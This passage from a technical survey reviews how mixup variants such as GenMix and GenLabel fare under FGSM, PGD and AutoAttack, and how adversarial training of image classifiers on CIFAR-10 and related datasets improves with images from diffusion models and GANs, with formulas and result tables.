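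Part of the robustness claim remains. The theorem is still included, though its formal statement is now in an appendix, and robustness is still listed among the findings in the introduction. The GenMix appendix still includes the assertion that wider margins guarantee robustness. In their conference slides, Sohn and colleagues advertised an improvement in robustness of "up to 7 – 10%" over mixup. Those figures match the two largest gains in the table of six datasets above, 7.3 points on dataset 446 and 9.8 on Iris, both with the nearest-neighbor version. That version's average gain over the six datasets was 2.9 points.

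The more modest abstract fits the evidence better. No independent group seems to have published a replication of GenMix or GenLabel, so almost everything known about their performance comes from the people who proposed them.

### Other mixup methods under attack

Tests of other mixup methods show how much the choice of attack matters. On CIFAR-10, Verma and colleagues measured accuracy under FGSM at 36.3% with standard training, 71.5% with mixup and 77.5% with manifold mixup. But they found that manifold mixup did not significantly improve accuracy against PGD, a multi-step attack. The original mixup experiments on ImageNet showed the same pattern. The large FGSM gains in the GenLabel preprint could easily have shrunk under PGD too.

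Mixup methods don't rank consistently under FGSM attack. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) compared published FGSM results and called them inconclusive. On CIFAR-100, methods that blend whole images did best, while on ImageNet the best was SaliencyMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Reported error rates for the same method on CIFAR-100 also differed visibly between papers, one of which gave no details of its set-up.

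*Puzzle Mix* (2020) used a stronger test. It compared its method, which chooses which parts of two images to combine, with other mixup methods under PGD on CIFAR-100 at a radius of 4/255. Puzzle Mix was the most robust, but the version tested also added adversarial perturbations to its training images with a probability of 10%. On TinyImageNet, the same addition lowered the method's FGSM error from 92.7% to 86.1% without increasing its error on clean images. The small amount of adversarial training may therefore explain the advantage under PGD, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of how the images were mixed.

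There seem to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of mixup variants under AutoAttack without adversarial training. The closest recent evidence concerns image classifiers in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) measured how changes in model design and training affect robustness to a combination of FGSM and PGD, then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack. In two of its set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences weren't statistically significant. It also cites the criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations can alter images enough to make them easy to detect. That helps with spotting attacks, but it doesn't make a classifier that fails under AutoAttack more robust.

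## Experiments that add generated data to adversarial training

Adversarial training protects a classifier far better than mixup methods. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, mixup with GenLabel got 14.32% accuracy under AutoAttack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports 78.58% for a network with plain adversarial training. Since 2021, much of the further progress has come from training on both real and generated images, without trying to place the generated ones between classes.

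### Why adversarial training needs more data

In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two parts of the min-max problem. For each batch of images, a typical CIFAR-10 recipe takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255 to search for the perturbation within 8/255 that raises the loss most, then updates the weights once to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training.

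Many recent recipes use a variant called TRADES, which minimizes

$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the classifier's output probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on unperturbed images. The second penalizes any change in the output under attack, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

A simple example shows why robustness takes more data. Suppose inputs have 3,072 coordinates, as CIFAR-10 photographs do, and each coordinate has a mean of 1 in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. One way to train a linear classifier is to flip the sign of every example from the second class and use the average of all the examples as the weights.

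With a single training example, this classifier gets about 98% of new inputs right, because the errors in its 3,072 weights mostly cancel out. But an L-infinity attacker with a radius of 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the absolute weights, and the errors add up in that sum, so robust accuracy is only about 1%. It rises to about 93% with ten training examples and almost 100% with a hundred.

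Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a model of this kind in 2018. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues point out in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that, more generally, robust models need an amount of data that grows polynomially with the input dimension. Too little data also causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the training loss keeps decreasing.

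In 2019, Carmon and colleagues and several other groups proposed adding unlabelled photographs from outside the training set, which greatly improved robust accuracy. Before Gowal and colleagues' work, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87% with extra photographs and 57.14% without them. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available because it contained offensive images.

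### Generating the extra images from the training set

Gowal and colleagues asked whether a generator trained only on the original 50,000 images could replace the outside photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original images.
2. Draw samples from the generator and let the ordinary classifier label them. These are called pseudo-labels.
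3. Train a new classifier adversarially on batches with a fixed share $r$ of real images.

The last step minimizes

$$r\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]+(1-r)\,\mathbb E_{\text{gen}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),\hat y(x))\Big],$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the pseudo-label. Setting $r=1$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

Gowal and colleagues began with a crude generator, a single Gaussian fitted to the pixels of each class. GenMix+GM uses the same class model, but they drew ordinary samples from it. The samples are extremely blurry, but adding a million of them raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37% when 80% of each batch was real images. This gain of 0.93 points is small but probably not due to chance, since ten runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points. Chance is also less likely because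 robust accuracy improved with every share of real images they tried between 50% and 90%.

Better generators improved robust accuracy more. The table shows robust accuracy for the same network trained with a million added images from each source, using the proportion of real images that worked best for that source. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, and lower is better. The next three columns show where each added image's nearest neighbor lies, judged by a network's features. Ideally, each column would contain a third of the images.

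| Added images | FID | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another added image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 54.44% |
| Mixup | 7.71 | 90% | 4% | 6% | Not reported |
| Gaussian per class | 117.62 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a VAE) | 26.44 | 12% | 12% | 76% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN (a GAN) | 13.78 | 15% | 15% | 70% | 55.99% |
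| StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | 2.57 | 28% | 27% | 45% | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 29% | 29% | 42% | 60.73% |

The diffusion model did best even though StyleGAN2 had a lower FID. The diffusion model's neighbors were also the most evenly spread, which suggests that variety matters as well as realism. The VAE and BigGAN were barely better than the blurry Gaussian samples, and the three differed by no more than about 1.5 standard deviations of a single run.

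Mixup images have a good FID but stay close to the training images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this closeness is why mixup does little for adversarial training. Measuring closeness is partly circular, since mixup makes each image by blending two training images, but it does illustrate how mixup differs from a generator, which can produce a horse that is not in the training set.

A generator can help even when it has seen no new data. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, note that the generator's architecture and training objective contain assumptions about images. Its samples pass those assumptions on to the classifier. GenMix's points depend on the class model in the same way.

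### When generated images are good enough

Gowal and colleagues gave conditions under which training on generated images alone would match training on unlimited real data. For a classifier of limited size, two are sufficient:

- The pseudo-labels are correct for all realistic images.
- The generator's distribution is the same as the real one.

No generator meets the second condition, and Gaussian samples are nowhere near it. If the classifier could be arbitrarily large, two weaker conditions could replace it:

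- The generator never produces an image within the attack radius of a realistic image but with a different pseudo-label.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

These weaker conditions explain how blurry samples can help. A large enough classifier can learn to classify unrealistic images correctly without misclassifying realistic ones, as long as the labels don't conflict.

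Experiments showed that the conditions needn't hold exactly. Lowering the labelling classifier's accuracy from 95.68% to 74.47% reduced the robust accuracy of the network in the table from 60.73% to 58.15%, still well above 54.44%. In another test, BigGAN images stood in for real data, and the training set was 99% Gaussian samples and 1% BigGAN images. When that 1% included all ten classes, the largest network's robust accuracy was 17.37 points higher than the smallest's, so a larger network can partly make up for a poor generator.

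The condition on conflicting labels is especially relevant to GenMix. Random samples rarely fall next to a real image of another class, but GenMix searches for points where two classes are equally probable. If the classes overlap, such a point may lie within the attack radius of a real example whose label should be certain. No conflict arises when the classes are far apart compared with the attack radius, because the points are then too far from any real image.

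Gowal and colleagues got their best result by training a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, with 100 million images from a diffusion model. The network reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture without generated images. This was also slightly higher than the accuracy of the earlier model trained with outside photographs. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 30.03% to 33.49%, and a smaller network's robust accuracy on SVHN rose from 56.83% to 60.90%.

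### Better generators and larger classifiers

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the diffusion model with a newer one, EDM. EDM takes the class as an input, so its images don't need pseudo-labels. With 50 million generated images, the same WideResNet architecture reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

The better generator also reduced the number of images needed. A smaller WideResNet reached 63.35% with one million EDM images. Gowal and colleagues had used 100 million of their own generated images and five times as many training epochs to get almost exactly the same result. Wang and colleagues also report that the new images eliminated robust overfitting.

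Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, kept Wang and colleagues' images but changed the classifier to a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. A vision transformer has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, so it usually needs more data. Their largest transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, so much of the gain came from longer training.

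*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses the diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. During adversarial training, a frozen diffusion model processes a slightly noisy copy of each image. An extra loss term encourages the classifier's features for the attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's features for the noisy copy. This raised a smaller transformer's accuracy under attack from 71.31% to 72.03%, averaged over repeated runs, and also improved its accuracy without attack. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, it raised the accuracy under attack of a convolutional network trained with generated images from 54.34% to 56.42%.

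Even without generated images, the feature method raises a WideResNet's robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. A control experiment suggests that training the feature network to generate images is important. When that network was instead trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% for generated images alone.

The table shows the main CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

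| Source | Classifier | Generated images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline | WideResNet | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet | 1 million | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet | 1 million | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet | 5 million | 92.58% | 67.92% |
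| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Wu and colleagues | Small transformer | 50 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* | Small transformer | 50 million, plus features | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Wu and colleagues | Large transformer | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The highest score in Bunzel's 2026 survey of the public leaderboard is slightly higher still, at 75.28%.

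Accuracy without attack rose along with robust accuracy throughout, so generated images don't simply raise one by lowering the other. The rows differ in training time as well as in the number of images. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a smaller WideResNet reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and 67.17% with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs. Beyond some point, more training seems to matter at least as much as more images.

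Progress by this route is taking more and more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, describes a model by Bartoldson and colleagues that reached about 74% with 300 million generated images and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The curve the group fitted to its results levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around $10^{30}$ operations, a billion times as many.

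The survey also offers evidence that the benefit isn't an artifact of weak attacks. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast the output can change with the input, so one can prove that no attack of a given radius can change a particular prediction. Adding generated images raised, by up to eight percentage points, the share of test examples with both a correct prediction and such a proof. Gradient masking can't inflate this share because measuring it doesn't involve running an attack.

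Some of the published gains depend on data from outside the original training set. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues' generated images raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to only 23.40% when the generator was trained on TinyImageNet alone. Robust accuracy reached 31.30% with a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet, so most of the larger gain depended on outside data. Gowal and colleagues also used a generator trained on ImageNet to reach 26.66% on TinyImageNet.

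### How much of the data should be real

The number of generated images available and their share of each training batch can be chosen separately. Wang and colleagues fixed the share, and with 50 million generated images, each epoch contained 10,000 real images and 40,000 generated ones. Over 2,000 epochs, the classifier saw each real image about 400 times and each generated image less than twice on average. Every epoch contained 50,000 images in total, so adding generated images didn't make epochs longer.

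The best share of real images in a batch depends on the generator. Batches with blurry Gaussian samples worked best when 80% of the images were real, while Wang and colleagues used 20% to 30% real images for CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues trained the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs with different shares of generated images and evaluated it with a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

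| Share of generated images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images alone did almost as well as the best mixture, which was 90% generated. The 0.21-point difference is about 21 of the 10,000 test images, so it is weak evidence that the mixture is better. The table does show that 50 million generated images are far more useful for training this network than 50,000 real ones, even though the generator learned from the same 50,000.

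Two other studies examine the proportion more closely, but only for accuracy on clean data, without adversarial training or attacks. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023), in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation*, proved an upper bound on the gap between a classifier's training error and its true error. One part of the bound is

$$\frac{a}{n+a}\,M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $n$ is the number of real examples, $a$ is the number of generated ones and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any event. Adding generated examples can shrink the rest of the bound, but this part grows towards $M\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. More samples can't fix a wrong generator.

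Zheng and colleagues also simulated two Gaussian classes. With ten real examples in 100 dimensions, adding samples from fitted Gaussians considerably narrowed the gap between training and test error. The gap must have narrowed mainly because the training error rose, not because the classifier improved. The classifier's weights are an average of the examples, and the generated examples are centered on averages of the same data, so on average they bring the weights no closer to their true values.

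Their tests on CIFAR-10 are more informative. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on images that have not been attacked. The network was trained with the usual random crops and flips.

| Generator | No generated images | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional DCGAN (an older GAN) | 94.69% | 94.43% | 93.86% | 92.63% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA (a newer GAN) | 94.69% | 94.74% | 95.04% | 94.28% |
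| EDM (a diffusion model) | 94.69% | 96.09% | 96.87% | 97.74% |

Images from the older GAN hurt accuracy more as more of them were added. The newer GAN's images helped slightly at best, while the diffusion model's images kept helping as their number grew. Without crops and flips, even the older GAN raised accuracy, from 82.85% to 88.59% with 300,000 images, so a generator can look useful because the baseline is poor.

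Kua and Song trained four kinds of generator and four kinds of classifier on six datasets, with no outside data. On CIFAR-10, adding eight images from a diffusion model for every real one raised the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, from 82.52% to 91.94%. A ResNet-18 started at 94.85% and gained nothing from any of the generators. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, adding only six EDM images for every real one raised a ResNet-18 from 94.4% to 96.7%. The difference is probably due to generator quality, since Kua and Song's three best CIFAR-10 generators had FIDs between 6.7 and 11.0, while EDM's is about 2.

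The generator accounts for only part of the large gain for ConvNeXt-V2. Kua and Song fixed the number of epochs, so adding eight generated images for every real one also gave the classifier about nine times as many training steps. When they replaced the generated images with the same number of cropped, rotated or otherwise altered real images, they still got most of the largest gains.

Their theory extends Zheng and colleagues' bound but is too loose to predict these results. For CIFAR-10, generated images can tighten a simplified version of the bound only if $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is well below about 0.005. Estimated lower limits on $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.77, yet three of the four generators clearly helped the weaker classifiers.

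According to the theory, extra data can lower a classifier's error only to the minimum its architecture allows. This may explain why generated images help adversarial training so much. EDM images added about three points to the clean accuracy of Zheng and colleagues' ResNets, which were already near 95%. Adversarially trained networks had much more room to improve because they started at about 57% robust accuracy.

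### Mixing classes during adversarial training

Mixing images between classes has a much weaker record here. Gowal and colleagues report that mixup and several other common augmentations had failed to improve adversarial training beyond random crops and flips. Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 recipe used both CutMix and generated images. Wang and colleagues built on their code but left out CutMix. With the same architecture and a million generated images, Rebuffi's recipe got 64.20% and Wang's got 65.54%. Wang's recipe also used a better generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CutMix, but the best results don't depend on it.

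Interpolated Adversarial Training mixes pairs of attacked images and, separately, pairs of clean ones. *Mixup Inference* (2019) and *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (2020) both summarize its results as higher accuracy on clean images and similar robustness. *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*'s own method averages an image with a more strongly perturbed version of itself, so it doesn't mix classes.

*Guided Interpolation for Adversarial Training* (2021) goes further and argues that plain mixup damages robustness because it makes the classifier's output change linearly between examples. This is plausible, since adversarial training trains the classifier to keep its output constant within the attack radius, while mixup trains it to start changing its output as soon as an input leaves a training example.

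GenLabel's labels would conflict less with adversarial training. In the earlier example with class means at 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, mixup gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 at $x=0.1$, and GenLabel gives it 0.00005. For an example at 0 and an attack radius of 0.1, adversarial training pushes that probability as close to zero as possible. This is a reason to expect density-based labels to suit adversarial training better than mixup's, although the GenLabel experiments didn't test this.

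Other methods combine mixing and adversarial attacks in different ways. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) describes both attacking a mixture of two images and mixing two images that have already been attacked. It also proposes optimizing the perturbations and the mixture together, and in one version the attack also sets the mixing coefficient. *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (2021) uses mixup to combine ordinary adversarial images with ones that stay on the manifold of realistic images. All of these methods set the label from the mixing weights, without checking how probable each class is at the resulting point.

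None of these studies combines ratio-controlled points with adversarial training, and Sohn and colleagues didn't try it with GenMix. In the earlier example, a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the points for $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.9$ only 0.044 apart. An attack of radius 0.05 could move either point past the other without changing its label, so naive adversarial training would require the classifier to output conflicting labels for the same input. One solution is to attack only the real examples. Another is to recompute each mixed point's label from the class densities after every attack step.

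The combination could still be useful, because adversarial training doesn't fully determine the boundary when the classes are far apart. For example, if the training examples are at 0 and 1 and the attack radius is 0.1, any boundary between 0.1 and 0.9 resists every allowed attack on them. An equiprobable point at 0.5 would pull the boundary to the middle, which might protect unusual test examples and help against attacks with a larger radius. This advantage disappears as the attack radius approaches half the distance between the classes, because adversarial training alone then forces the boundary to the middle.

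If anything, current practice favours images that clearly belong to one class. When Wang and colleagues trained with only a million generated images, they generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This probably removes most of the ambiguous images, which are the kind GenMix is designed to make. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also cites evidence that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones. Adversarial training may need few ambiguous images, because the attack already pushes each training image towards the decision boundary. But Wang and colleagues used every generated image in their larger runs, so the most robust models don't depend on removing the ambiguous ones.
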